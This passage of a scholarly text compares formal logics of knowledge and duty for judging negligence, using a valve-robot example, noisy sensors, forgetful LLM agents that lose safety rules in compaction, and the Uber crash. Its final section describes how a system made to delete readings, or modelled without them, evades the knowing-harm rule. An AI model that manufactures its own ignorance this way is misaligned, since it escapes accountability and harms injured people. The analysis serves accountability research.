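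The same verdict applies to every other run in which the valve opens onto a worker. The robot without a sensor is just as guilty, and so is a robot that reads a faulty sensor, sees "out" and opens the valve. To excuse them, one would have to apply the test of foresight to each occasion instead of to a type of result, but Broersen's logic contains no normal person to apply it to. It is also unclear how much of the robot's position this person should share, since a normal person who had skipped the check would not know where the worker was either.

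### A duty to know

Another approach makes knowledge the content of a duty. In standard deontic logic, Oφ ("it ought to be the case that φ") means that φ is true in every ideal alternative to the actual world. "The robot ought to know that the worker is in the tunnel" then becomes O K_r in. Such formulas lead to Åqvist's paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation (Åqvist 1967)* illustrates with a bank guard called Jones. Let r mean that a robbery is under way.

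1. A robbery is under way: r.
2. Jones ought to know that a robbery is under way: O K_j r.
3. Whatever anyone knows is true, so K_j r → r is a law of logic.
4. In standard deontic logic, if φ → ψ is a law, then so is Oφ → Oψ. Hence O K_j r → O r.
5. From steps 2 and 4 it follows that O r: a robbery ought to be under way.

Step 1 only explains why anyone would accept step 2. The rest follows from the meaning of O. If Jones knows of a robbery in every ideal alternative, then every ideal alternative contains a robbery. By the same argument, O K_r in implies that the worker ought to be in the tunnel.

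A weaker logic of knowledge does not avoid the paradox. Li points out that the paradox already arises when standard deontic logic is combined with KT, which has the laws K and T but neither 4 nor 5. A duty to *believe* that a robbery is under way would avoid the paradox, but in an ideal world without robberies it would require the guard to believe something false.

Broersen avoids the paradox by allowing only duties to act, but this is not enough if the result of the act can itself be knowledge. Anyone who sees to it that they know r also sees to it that r, and Broersen proves that his basic duty operator has all the properties of standard deontic logic. A duty on Jones to see to it that he knows of a robbery would therefore imply a duty to see to it that there is one.

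The most natural repair is a duty to know *whether* a robbery is under way, O(K_j r ∨ K_j ¬r). Since knowledge is factive, this implies O(r ∨ ¬r), which is trivial. Hulstijn's *Need to Know* develops the idea in a logic of questions, where the duty is to know the answer to a question, and shows that the paradox no longer follows. The logic is intended for access control, where a policy has to specify what someone in a given role needs to know.

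In its simplest form, the repair still has an odd consequence. Suppose that robberies ought not to happen, O¬r. Then no ideal alternative has a robbery, and since Jones knows in each whether there is one, he knows that there is none. Hence O K_j ¬r, so even during a robbery Jones ought to know that there is none, which is impossible. A conditional duty avoids this by requiring that Jones know about the robbery in the best alternatives that contain one. For the bank, this implies only that a robbery is under way in the best alternatives with a robbery. But if the logic allows one to drop the condition whenever it is true, Åqvist's paradox returns.

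In the valve example, the robot would have a duty to know whether the worker is inside when it can open the valve. It breaches this duty in run 3, but also in runs 4, 7 and 8, and in two of those it sensibly waits. Requiring that harm also follows leaves only run 3. The robot without a sensor still counts as guilty, because it does not know where the worker is either. It could be excused by a principle in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021), that an agent that does not know how to fulfil an obligation should in principle have an excuse for not fulfilling it. The robot with a sensor has no such excuse, because at time 0 it knew how to find out whether the worker was inside.

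### What an agent knows if everything works

Lomuscio and Sergot, in *Extending interpreted systems with some deontic concepts*, add norms to interpreted systems directly. They divide each agent's local states into *green* states, which its specification allows, and *red* states, which it does not. Write g_i for "agent i is in a green state" and □ for "in all global states". Norms and knowledge then combine in several ways:

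- O_i φ = □(g_i → φ). Whenever agent i functions correctly, φ holds.
- O_j K_i φ = □(g_j → K_i φ). Whenever agent j functions correctly, i has the information to know φ.
- K̂_i^j φ = K_i(g_j → φ). Agent i knows φ on the assumption that j functions correctly.

Lomuscio and Sergot warn against reading O_i as "it is obligatory for i that" and say that many other senses of "ought to know" are missing from their logic.

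The colours can express a standard for the valve robot. Suppose the modeller makes "not looked" red, the robot's other local states at times 0 and 1 green, and every later state red if the robot skipped the check. Then O_r(EX opened → (K_r in ∨ K_r ¬in)) is true, meaning that a correctly functioning robot that can open the valve knows whether the worker is inside. Run 3 falls short of this standard only because the modeller made "not looked" red. For the robot without a sensor, the modeller could make that state green. The colours also belong to the robot's local states, which are the same in runs 3 and 7, so they cannot separate the harmful run from the lucky one. Lomuscio and Sergot's *Deontic Interpreted Systems* mentions colouring whole runs, which could separate them, but does not pursue it.

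The operator K̂_i^j looks more promising, since "what the robot would know if everything worked" sounds close to "what the robot should have known". Suppose the sensor can get stuck and then always shows "out". It can be modelled as an agent s whose red states are those where it is stuck. A robot that reads "out" does not know that the tunnel is empty, because the sensor may be stuck. But the tunnel is empty in every state that the robot cannot distinguish from the actual one and where the sensor works, so K̂_r^s ¬in is true. The formula is true even if the sensor is stuck and the worker is inside. This is possible because the operator obeys the laws K, 4 and 5 but not T. The operator can therefore express the excuse that the robot trusted a faulty sensor, which K_r could not.

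The operator changes nothing for a robot that never looked. After a skip, the robot cannot tell whether the worker is inside or outside, and the sensor may be working in either case, so assuming that it works leaves both possibilities open. In general, K_i φ implies K̂_i^j φ, because the assumption removes states that i would otherwise have to consider, without adding to what i has observed.

Applying the operator to the robot itself gives a worse result. The robot has the same local state in every state it cannot distinguish from the actual one. If that local state, "not looked", is red, g_r is false in all of them, so g_r → φ is vacuously true for every φ. After the skip, the robot would "know", on the assumption that it was functioning correctly, both that the worker was inside and that the worker was outside.

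### A reference observer

The comparison requires a better-informed agent, rather than the same agent with more favourable assumptions. An example invented for illustration adds to the valve model an observer n that makes no moves. Its local state contains everything in the robot's local state and, from time 1 on, the sensor reading, even if the robot has not looked, so n knows everything the robot knows. The robot *should have known* φ if n knows φ and the robot does not (K_n φ ∧ ¬K_r φ).

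At time 1 in run 3, the robot's local state is "not looked", and n's is "not looked, sensor shows in". The worker is inside in every state that n cannot distinguish from this one. K_n AX(opened → harm) is therefore true, although K_r AX(opened → harm) is false. The corresponding rule is

AG(K_n AX(opened → harm) → AX ¬opened),

read along the finished run as before. Runs 1 and 3 break it. In the tunnel without a sensor, n sees no more than the robot does, so the innocent robot does not break it. Nor does a robot that relied on a stuck sensor, because n would have seen "out" as well.

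Two of the earlier rules are extreme cases of this one. If n sees only what the robot sees, this rule is the same as the knowing-harm rule. If n can distinguish all global states, K_n φ is equivalent to φ, and in the valve model the rule gives the same verdicts as the outcome rule. Negligence lies somewhere between the two, depending on what n can observe.

The construction assumes there is a fact about what the sensor would have shown. This is fine as long as the worker stays put and the sensor reading affects nothing. If the check took a minute and the worker was walking about, or if the sensor beeped and scared the worker out of the tunnel, the modeller would have to decide what n sees in a run where nobody checked.

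*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) makes a similar substitution, but with degrees of blame. A doctor gives a drug to a patient with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor did not consider it possible that the drug would kill the patient, so the degree of blame is 0 relative to the doctor's actual epistemic state. A lawyer might argue that the doctor should have known about the side effect, which is well documented in the medical literature, and should have measured the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high relative to the state the doctor would have been in after measuring it. The definition of blame can be applied to either state, and the lawyer has to persuade the court to use the second. *Responsibility and blame* adds a third option, the agent's state after the action, and notes that different legal theories have used all three.

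The doctor lacks general knowledge as well as an observation. In an interpreted system, every agent knows whatever is true in all runs. So a system that represents a doctor who has not read the literature must include runs in which the drug is safe for such patients, and n must have information that rules out those runs.

### A missed opportunity to find out

Since the careless and the innocent robot differ at time 0, a rule can also refer to that moment directly. Write W_r for K_r in ∨ K_r ¬in, "the robot knows whether the worker is inside". With the operator Y ("one step earlier") that Gladyshev and colleagues use, a formula constructed for illustration is

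harm ∧ Y¬W_r ∧ YY K_r EX W_r.

The three conditions are that there is harm, that one step ago the robot did not know where the worker was, and that two steps ago it knew it could find out. At time 2, all three hold only in run 3. In run 1 the robot knew where the worker was, and in run 7 nobody got hurt. The third condition is false for the robot without a sensor. Replacing "harm" with "opened" gives a rule against endangering people, which the robot also breaks in run 7.

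The formula depends on the sensor being perfect. If the sensor can get stuck on "out", the robot can't know from reading "out" that the tunnel is empty. K_r EX W_r is then false at time 0, so under the formula a robot that skips the check is not responsible, even if the sensor fails only once in a million readings.

The operator K̂ solves this problem. Ŵ_r abbreviates K̂_r^s in ∨ K̂_r^s ¬in. A robot that takes a reading and assumes the sensor works will have an answer, whatever the actual state of the tunnel and the sensor. K_r EX Ŵ_r is therefore true at time 0. Replacing W_r with Ŵ_r makes the robot that skipped the check responsible again, but not the robot that read a false "out".

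The table compares the rules in four cases where the valve opens onto a worker. The strict liability row assumes that the lawmaker has imposed it, and the missed opportunity row uses Ŵ_r.

| Rule | Skipped a working sensor (run 3) | Had no sensor | Read a stuck sensor | Skipped a stuck sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | violation | violation | violation | violation |
| Harm after a breach of the duty to know whether | violation | violation | violation | violation |
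| Reference observer | violation | no violation | no violation | no violation |
| Missed opportunity | violation | no violation | no violation | violation |

The last two rules give different verdicts on the robot that skipped a stuck sensor. It missed a chance to look, but the sensor would have shown "out", and the robot might well have opened the valve anyway. *AUDITA* (2026), a framework for auditing failures in systems of several agents, follows negligence law in examining duty, breach, causation and harm separately. An audit can find that an agent was negligent but that its negligence did not contribute to the outcome, so skipping the stuck sensor can be a breach without being a cause of the injury.

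### The hospital that cannot plead ignorance

Pacuit and colleagues describe a patient, Mary, who has a heart attack in St. Gibson's hospital. Unlike Uma, who was at home when her neighbour fell ill, the hospital "cannot plead ignorance". It has to be aware of Mary's condition at all times. They do not formalise this example and only sketch what it would require. The hospital must set up procedures that guarantee K_u G(r) at every moment, where r is the action of treating the next patient. It also cannot assume that all its staff share the same values, so it needs rewards and punishments that make them act as if they did.

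Taken literally, this condition has a problem with factivity, much like Åqvist's paradox. Since only truths can be known, staff can know at every moment that treating the next patient is good only if there is always a patient who needs treatment. The conditional G(r) → K_u G(r) seems closer to what Pacuit and colleagues intend. It requires that, at every moment, if treatment is good, the staff know that it is.

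The idea of a missed opportunity fits the hospital quite well. Suppose the hospital has reliable heart monitors. When it admitted Mary, it knew it could attach one and would then always know whether she was having an attack. The formula K_h EX AG(K_h attack ∨ K_h ¬attack), where h is the hospital, was true at that point. If nobody attached a monitor and Mary died unnoticed, the hospital missed its opportunity.

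But Uma also had an opportunity, because she could have knocked on Sam's door every hour and knew that this would tell her whether he was ill. A formula about opportunities therefore does not distinguish her from the hospital, although she did nothing wrong by staying at home. The hospital took on a duty to look when it admitted Mary, but Uma has no such duty towards her neighbours. Failing to find out is negligent only if the agent had a duty to find out. In *AUDITA*, too, an omission is a breach only relative to a declared duty. The formula for the valve also needs to include a duty to check before opening it.

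### Measuring what a company should have known

Perrier defines several kinds of culpable ignorance using his score for checks, which combines a check's cost with its error rate. If a company's best available check for a fact scores at least θ, the company has *constructive knowledge* of that fact, which means the law treats it as knowing the fact because it ought to have known. The threshold θ depends on the context and represents what a reasonable company would do. The one-second reading of the valve sensor scored about 0.91, so with θ = 0.8, the robot's operator has constructive knowledge of the worker's position in run 3.

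On this proposal, a company is reckless if it relies on a procedure despite evidence that the procedure scores dangerously low. Perrier's example is a driverless-car company that sends its cars out in snow even though it validated their vision system only in sunny weather and found high error rates in simulated winter conditions. Using a high-stakes system without any validation could also be evidence of recklessness.

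Negligence is a more general failure, which Perrier measures with an index of the company's capacity to know:

index = Σ w(φ)·[S(φ) ≥ θ(φ)] / Σ w(φ).

The sums range over the legally important facts φ. Each has a weight w(φ) and a threshold θ(φ), and S(φ) is the score of the best check for it. The square bracket equals 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the worker's position has weight 3, the pipe's condition has weight 1, and both have a threshold of 0.8. If only the hour-long inspection, which scores about 0.003, can reveal the pipe's condition, the index is 3/4. A company is negligent if it fails to invest in the systems needed to keep the index reasonably high. For example, a company is negligent if it trains a diagnostic system mainly on patients from one demographic group and never builds the tests that would show how it performs on others. The index is the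 same in all eight runs because it describes the company's systems rather than a particular course of events.

It is unclear which checks count as available. In another example, a bank fails to detect money laundering because it has kept an old rule-based system, although it has the data and staff to build a much better one. Perrier counts the score of the system the bank never built, which puts the bank over the threshold for constructive knowledge. He also says the bank's index for detecting such fraud is unreasonably low. With a single threshold, these claims conflict, because any fact whose best score reaches the threshold raises the index. The definitions are consistent if constructive knowledge covers checks the company could build and the index covers only those it has built.

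### Failing to recognise a danger

An agent can also observe enough and still fail to recognise what it has observed. In *Logic of Knowledge and Cognitive Ability*, Tao and Zhang (2025) discuss the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a major road. The car's system detected her six seconds before the crash but classified her as an unknown object. It did not determine that emergency braking was necessary until 1.3 seconds before impact. The system relied on a backup driver to intervene but had no means of alerting the driver. By Tao and Zhang's account, the driver was watching television on her phone, and prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. Tao and Zhang argue that the system should have warned the driver even though it could not identify the object.

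Their logic gives each agent a *cognition* relation between states in addition to indistinguishability. It selects some of the states that the agent cannot distinguish, based on how the agent has processed its information, and may leave out the actual state. The formula A_a φ is true if agent a has an action that leads to φ from every selected state. Since the actual state may be left out, A_a φ does not imply φ, so a car can be wrong about its situation in a way that K does not allow.

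Tao and Zhang interpret the axiom A_a φ → K_a A_a φ as meaning that a car able to foresee a collision knows that it can, and should therefore alert the driver. But this applies only to dangers that the car recognises. The axioms also imply ¬A_a φ → K_a ¬A_a φ, so a car that could not foresee the collision would know that it could not. This describes inadvertence as poorly as law 5 does.

The formal definition also differs from the informal explanation, in which A_a φ means that the agent can foresee that its *current* action leads to φ. The formal definition requires only that the agent can foresee this for some action. After seeing the worker, the valve robot would satisfy A_r harm even if it was about to wait, because opening the valve is one of its options. And if no possible course of events includes some action, A_a φ is vacuously true for every φ, even a contradiction. One of the axioms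 rules this out, but the definition does not, and the proof that the axiom is valid assumes that a suitable course of events exists.

A reference observer can represent the car's failure if the observer's local state includes a correct classification of what the sensors detected. The ordinary operator K cannot represent it, because K covers everything that the agent's information implies. If the car's sensor data were enough to identify a pedestrian, then by definition the car knew that the pedestrian was there. The driver is accused of missing an opportunity, since she could have seen the pedestrian by watching the road and it was her job to watch it.

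### Whether the agent had to know that it should check

The formula for a missed opportunity requires the robot to have known at time 0 that reading the sensor would settle the matter. Suppose it did not know this because it did not know what the sensor was for. Replying that it should have consulted the manual raises the same question, since the robot must then have known that the manual would help.

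This regress must end if the run has a beginning. If the robot knew that it could learn from the manual how to find out, the formula K_r EX K_r EX W_r was true, and each further step adds another K_r EX. If one of these formulas was true early enough, the robot's ignorance traces back to something it knowingly left undone. If none was, the robot never knew of any way to find out, so it must be blameless under the missed-opportunity rule.

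The law does not always acquit in such cases. The *Model Penal Code*'s definition of negligence does not require the person to have perceived any earlier risk. Negligence may be the only fault-based charge available against someone who creates a risk without noticing it. In the UK, as Ashton explains, recklessness now requires that the accused was aware of the risk. If negligence also required awareness at some earlier moment, someone who was never aware of anything relevant could be liable only under strict liability.

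One could drop the requirement that the robot knew about the check and replace K_r EX W_r with EX W_r, so that it is enough that the robot could have found out. This ends the regress, but it also blames a robot for not pressing an unlabelled button that happened to show the inside of the tunnel. The reference observer allows a compromise:

harm ∧ Y¬W_r ∧ YY K_n EX W_r.

The robot is now responsible if an observer n with a reasonable agent's information would have known that checking would settle the matter. This requires n's local state at time 0 to include what a reasonable agent would know about the sensor. The modeller stipulates what n knows, so the regress does not start again with n.

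### Choosing the reasonable standard

This stipulation can decide the case, but it doesn't yet account for how likely the harm was or how much the check would have cost. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes using the Hand formula, from the 1947 American case *United States v. Carroll Towing*. Under this formula, it is negligent to omit a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm times the loss. With the earlier figures, a check costs 1 and the expected loss without it is 10, so the robot has to check. If the tunnel were occupied one time in a thousand, the expected loss would be 0.1, and the robot could skip the check.

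*Operational Agency* suggests taking the probabilities and losses from an AI system's own risk assessments. These assessments are useful evidence of recklessness, which depends on the risk the agent was aware of. They are less suitable for negligence, because a system that carelessly underestimated a danger would then be expected to take fewer precautions against it.

*Acting with AI* (2026) instead proposes a standard for developers that concerns a system's design. An AI agent meets this *Reasonable Agent Standard* if its interface and architecture enforce certain norms of joint planning, for example through gates that check constraints. A valve controller that could not open the valve without a sensor reading would have such a gate. One reason for the proposal is that most judges and juries lack the machine learning expertise to decide whether an AI system's output was reasonable. If logs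 are missing or selective, a court could hold this against whoever controlled the logging.

Judging a group also requires deciding whose information matters. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) discusses fishermen who together wipe out a fish population. How much blame they deserve depends on whether they could have coordinated at a reasonable cost, for instance by fining anyone who overfished, and each of them may have a different view of that. Because it is unclear what a group's epistemic state would be, the paper also considers using what society thinks a reasonable agent should believe.

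That view changes over time. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that it is hard to hold users of AI agents liable for negligence, because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt and the user cannot always foresee them. As the risks become more widely known, users will have less of an excuse. So two users could do the same thing with the same information a few years apart, and only the second would be negligent.

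Better technology can raise the standard too. Ashton reports Abbott's argument that if one standard applied to both human drivers and automated vehicles, improvements in the vehicles would eventually subject people to what is in effect strict negligence. Similarly, if the reference observer n's local state includes everything the best available sensors can detect, a human driver is at fault for failing to see things no human could have seen. The more n observes, the closer the rule comes to the outcome rule.

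## What the agent could observe and remember

The modeller chooses what information the valve robot has, just as with the reference observer. So far the robot has had an error-free sensor and a perfect memory. Without either of these, several verdicts change, even though the worker, the valve and the injuries stay the same.

### A robot that forgets

In a variant constructed for illustration, an idle step separates the robot's two moves, so that it can have a reading at one time and forget it by the next. At time 1, its local state is "seen in", "seen out" or "not looked", as before. During the idle step, a robot that checked loses the reading but remembers that it checked. At time 2, its local state is "checked" in runs 1, 2, 5 and 6, and "not looked" in the other four. It then opens the valve or waits.

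In run 1, the robot knows at time 1 that the worker is inside. At time 2, when it has to choose, it can't tell run 1 from run 5, where the tunnel is empty, so it no longer knows that the worker is inside. Opening the valve in run 1 therefore doesn't violate the knowing-harm rule. But under the known-safe rule, opening the valve in run 5 becomes a violation, because the robot has forgotten that it is safe to do so.

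The missed-opportunity formula needs an extra Y for the idle step. It then holds in run 3 and also in run 1, where the robot looked but forgot the result. One could instead require that the robot knew it could find out and still have the answer when it had to choose, K_r EX EX W_r. This is false at time 0 because the robot always forgets. The new requirement therefore excuses the robot in run 1, but also in run 3, since looking would have been pointless.

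The assumption of *perfect recall* rules out such forgetting. *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, by Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi, defines it using the list of local states an agent has gone through so far, without immediate repetitions. An agent has perfect recall if its list is the same at any two points it cannot distinguish. The forgetful robot lacks perfect recall because it cannot distinguish run 1 from run 5 at time 2, although its list is "start, seen in, checked" in run 1 and "start, seen out, checked" in run 5. Equivalently, once an agent with perfect recall has ruled out a run, it never considers that run possible again. According to *Characterizing perfect recall using next-step temporal operators* (2010), the agent does this by excluding any history in which it would have gone through different states of knowledge from those it remembers.

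The definition of perfect recall only covers what enters the local state. If a modeller gives the robot the local state "checked" at time 1 in both runs, its list of local states is "start, checked" in each. The robot then formally has perfect recall, although it never learns anything from its sensor. An agent with perfect recall may also remember observations that are out of date. If the worker could walk about, the robot would remember the reading without knowing the worker's current location.

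An agent that remembers its past observations can cope with losing a sensor. *Changing Observations in Epistemic Temporal Logic* (Barrière, Maubert and colleagues, 2018) keeps the system fixed and adds an operator Δ^o, which means "the agent now observes the system in way o". Two histories are indistinguishable to the agent only if they looked alike at every moment, given how it was observing at the time. After a sensor fails, the agent can therefore still tell apart two conditions that the remaining sensors alone could never distinguish, because the failed sensor had already provided the necessary information. If the valve sensor breaks after the check, a robot with perfect recall still knows where the worker is.

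Agents built on large language models forget in much the same way as the robot. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and this limit is called its context window. When an agent's history outgrows the window, the agent replaces it with a shorter version, which is called *compaction*. The shorter version becomes part of the agent's new internal state, and whatever it leaves out no longer reaches the model (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026). *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) gives the example of a medical agent that reads of a patient's penicillin allergy, loses the note in compaction and recommends amoxicillin, a related drug. This example matches run 1 with a forgetful robot. In the paper's measurements on 20 real agent configurations, 53% of safety rules survived one round of a standard compaction method and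 10% survived five.

### A sensor that is sometimes wrong

In this variant, the robot keeps its readings, but the sensor is wrong 1% of the time, whether the tunnel is occupied or empty. The worker is inside one time in a thousand. Each of the four runs with a check now has two versions, one with a correct reading and one with a false one.

If the robot reads "out", the probability that the worker is inside after all is

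P(in | "out") = (0.001 × 0.01) / (0.001 × 0.01 + 0.999 × 0.99) ≈ 0.00001,

or about 1 in 99,000. Yet K_r ¬in is false, because the robot cannot rule out the runs in which the sensor is wrong. After either reading both positions remain possible, so the robot never *knows* where the worker is. Kuznets (2024), in *Communication Modalities*, reports a more general result for networks whose members can fail in any way, including by having false memories. In such a network no agent can know that any event took place, even in a run where everything works, because it cannot rule out that its whole record is fake.

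The table shows which runs violate each rule. The missed-opportunity row uses W_r, and the reference observer n remembers every reading.

| Rule | Perfect sensor and memory | Forgets the reading | Sensor errs 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Knowing-harm | 1 | none | none |
| Known-safe | 1, 3, 7 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| Know-how (basic formula) | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
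| Reference observer | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | none |
| Missed opportunity | 3 | 1, 3 | none |

Every real sensor sometimes errs. With such a sensor, the known-safe rule forbids ever opening the valve and the knowing-harm rule forbids nothing, so neither is much use to an engineer.

Degrees of belief avoid this. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, by Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, treats a noisy reading as making the agent more confident of a fact without guaranteeing it, and the agent may need several readings. A single "in" raises the probability that the worker is inside from 0.1% to only 9%, because the tunnel is usually empty, so false alarms outnumber correct ones. If errors are independent, a second "in" raises it to 91% and a third to 99.9%. A robot that opened the valve after one such reading would be taking a 9% risk, which suggests recklessness. After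 three, it would be practically certain of the harm, which is enough for knowledge under the *Model Penal Code*, although K_r in would still be false.

Another approach keeps the logic free of numbers. Kuznets traces to Moses, and to later work by Moses and Shoham, a definition of belief as knowledge on the assumption that the agent is working correctly:

B_i φ = K_i(correct_i → φ).

This definition of belief resembles the operator K̂ of Lomuscio and Sergot, with the sensor counted as part of the agent. After reading "out", the robot therefore believes that the tunnel is empty. But the definition doesn't include the sensor's error rate. The robot would form the same belief with a sensor that was wrong half the time, even though the readings would carry no information. The probabilities are therefore needed to judge whether the belief is well founded.

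More sensors can restore knowledge itself. If at most f sources are faulty, a message that f + 1 sources agree on must be true, because at least one of those sources is working. If the robot has two sensors and at most one can be wrong, it knows that the tunnel is empty when both read "out". This relies on the model excluding any run in which both sensors fail together, which would be hard to defend if they shared a power supply.

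### Acting on a false belief

Suppose the single sensor reads "out" while the worker is inside, and the robot opens the valve. The robot's belief that the worker is out is false but well founded, with odds of about 99,000 to 1 in its favour.

The robot violated the outcome rule because the worker was hurt, and the known-safe rule because it did not know that opening the valve was harmless. It is also responsible under the basic know-how formula, since it knew that waiting would hurt nobody. It is responsible under Beckers's definition too, because by the robot's own probabilities, opening the valve raised the chance of an injury from zero to 1 in 99,000, and the definition has no minimum level of risk.

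The knowing-harm rule and the missed-opportunity rule, including the version with Ŵ_r, both excuse the robot. The reference-observer rule does too, as it did with the stuck sensor. But now it also excuses the robot that never looked in run 3, because n relies on the same fallible readings and never knows that the worker is inside. If the rule instead refers to what n believes on the assumption that the sensor works, run 3 is again a violation whenever the sensor would have shown "in".

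The known-safe rule can allow the excuse in the same way, by replacing K_r with B_r. The robot may then open the valve after reading "out" but not after reading "in" or skipping the check. This seems the most reasonable version of the rule for a sensor with a low error rate.

A drawback of using belief in the knowing-harm rule is that the robot can then violate the rule without injuring anyone. This happens if the sensor wrongly shows "in" and the robot opens the valve anyway, believing that it will injure someone. Violating the knowing-harm rule therefore no longer implies violating the outcome rule, since that earlier result depended on knowledge being factive. *Responsibility and blame* shows the same separation between belief and outcome with a firing squad in which one of ten marksmen has a live bullet. A marksman's degree of blame depends on the probabilities he assigns before firing.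 If he has the live bullet but is certain he doesn't, his degree of responsibility for the death is 1 and his degree of blame is 0. If he wrongly thinks he has it, his degree of responsibility is 0 and his degree of blame is 1.

### Before the choice, with the choice and after the outcome

What an agent knows also depends on the stage of the decision. Game theorists distinguish *ex ante* knowledge, which does not depend on what the agent now chooses, *ex interim* knowledge, which takes into account its own choice but not others' simultaneous choices, and *ex post* knowledge, which takes everyone's choices into account. *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) expresses all three in a stit logic. X means "at the next moment", [r]^X φ means that r's choice guarantees φ at the next moment, and [Ags]^X φ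 means that all agents' choices together guarantee it. The last column applies the definitions to the robot's second move in run 1, with a perfect sensor and memory.

| Stage | Formula | What the robot knows in run 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | □K_r □Xφ | the worker will be inside |
| Ex interim | K_r [r]^X φ | there will be an injury |
| Ex post | X K_r Y [Ags]^X φ | there was an injury |

If an agent knows something at one stage, it also knows it at the next. Before it chooses (ex ante), the robot does not know that there will be an injury, because it could still wait.

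Ramírez Abarca and Broersen use the example of a bomb squad. Luther and Benji must each cut a wire on one of two linked bombs, and which wires are safe depends on whether a colleague, Ethan, has secured the detonators. Ethan has secured only Benji's. In one version, neither man knows this, both cut the red wire, and Luther unknowingly sets off his bomb. In the other, Luther is a traitor who has found out what Ethan did. He knows the state of the detonators ex ante, and he knows ex interim, as he cuts the red wire, that his bomb will explode. The blast is too powerful for anyone to tell which bomb caused it, so even ex post Benji does not know that Luther was responsible.

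The outcome rule needs none of the three kinds of knowledge. Broersen's versions of the knowing-harm and known-safe rules use ex interim knowledge, while the CTLK versions use a conditional that the robot knows before it chooses. The two agree as long as the robot knows which move it is making. The know-how view needs ex ante knowledge because it concerns actions the agent did not take. The view that the agent should have known also needs it, either the agent's own at an earlier moment or a better-informed observer's. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) likewise holds that an agent deserves blame only if, before acting, it assigned some probability to its action affecting the outcome.

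None of these views needs ex post knowledge, and it is a poor basis for blame. If blame depended on it, the doctor in *Responsibility and blame* would become more blameworthy simply because the patient's death made the drug a likelier cause. What an agent learns afterwards matters more for its next duty, such as calling an ambulance. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) uses "ex post" differently, to describe the attribution of responsibility, which requires everyone's choices and the result. A judgment made after the event can still depend entirely on what the agent knew before it.

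### Knowing what one is doing

K_r in CTLK cannot express that the robot knows it is opening the valve, because runs 1 and 2 share a global state until the robot makes its second move. To express this, the indistinguishability relation has to link pairs of a state and a choice. After a skip there are four pairs, since the worker is in or out and the robot opens or waits. The robot can tell the pairs with "open" from those with "wait", but not those with "in" from those with "out".

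The pairs also help with a problem from the discussion of duties. After a skip, the logic of Pacuit and colleagues gave the robot no duty to wait, since opening the valve is just as good if the tunnel is empty. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) discusses John Horty's coin puzzles, one of which has the same structure. A coin lies hidden on a table. A correct bet on which side is up wins €10, a wrong bet wins nothing, and anyone who declines to bet gets €10. One should decline. But if the coin shows heads, betting on heads is equally good, so a logic that determines the best action separately in each state does not produce a duty to decline.

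Ramírez Abarca and Broersen instead compare each choice with the others across all the states the agent cannot rule out. Declining is at least as good as either bet in both states, and better in one, so the agent *subjectively* ought to decline. The pairs make this comparison possible by matching "bet on heads" in one state with "bet on heads" in the other. By the same reasoning, the robot that skipped the check ought to wait, and it breaches this duty in runs 3 and 7, just as it violates the known-safe rule.

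Pairs allow for agents that do not know what they are doing. Ethan might disable one of two detonators without being able to tell them apart. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen criticise a logic by Lorini and colleagues in which agents always know which action they perform, because it rules out ignorance of one's own action as a possible excuse. That excuse would apply to a robot that sends the command to close a valve but opens it because its wires are crossed.

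An agent may also not know what others are doing at the same moment. Suppose that opening the valve injures the worker only if an operator starts a pump at the same instant. The robot and the operator can both see the worker, and both go ahead. In Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's logic, an agent cannot know ex interim what another agent's choice will bring about unless the result is already settled. Neither the robot nor the operator therefore knows that the worker will be injured, and the knowing-harm rule excuses both. Both violate the known-safe rule. Both are also responsible under the basic know-how formula, because each knew that holding back would prevent the injury.

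The robot may know more if it has information about the operator's strategy. Huang and van der Meyden (2014), in *A Temporal Logic of Strategic Knowledge*, treat each agent's strategy as an additional agent, so a formula can express what the robot could deduce from its observations together with its own strategy, the operator's, or both. If the operator always starts the pump at that point, the robot's observations and the operator's strategy together imply that opening the valve will injure the worker. This supports a charge of knowingly causing harm only if the robot actually had information about the operator's strategy.

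### Excusing a system by keeping it ignorant

The example of the forgetful robot shows a loophole in the knowing-harm rule. If a designer made the controller delete each reading before it had to act, no run would violate the rule. An expert for the defence could get the same result by leaving the reading out of the robot's local states when modelling the robot.

In general, merging local states makes more points indistinguishable to the agent, so it knows fewer facts about the world. Merging can therefore remove violations of the knowing-harm rule but not create them, while the reverse holds for the known-safe rule. The know-how view is also open to abuse. In the earlier variant with two tunnels, the basic formula excuses a robot that has forgotten which tunnel the worker is in, because the robot no longer knows which valve is safe to open.

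An agent with a short memory can cause harm without any such scheme. As Uber's test car approached Elaine Herzberg, its system classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash*. It could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk, and she was not. *Blind Spot*, a summary of the investigators' findings, adds that the system restarted its tracking with each new classification and so failed to recognise that she was moving into the car's path.

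One way to address the loophole is to make indistinguishability depend on all the information that reached the system, whether or not the system kept it. Two points would then be indistinguishable only if the system had received the same inputs up to each point. If several components received the inputs, one could pool their information, as in distributed knowledge. The forgetful robot in run 1 would again violate the knowing-harm rule, and Uber's system would count as having the information that Herzberg was moving. With a similar aim, *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) defines what each party knew or should have known by an objective standard, so that nobody can escape responsibility by manufacturing ignorance, for example through incomplete documentation.

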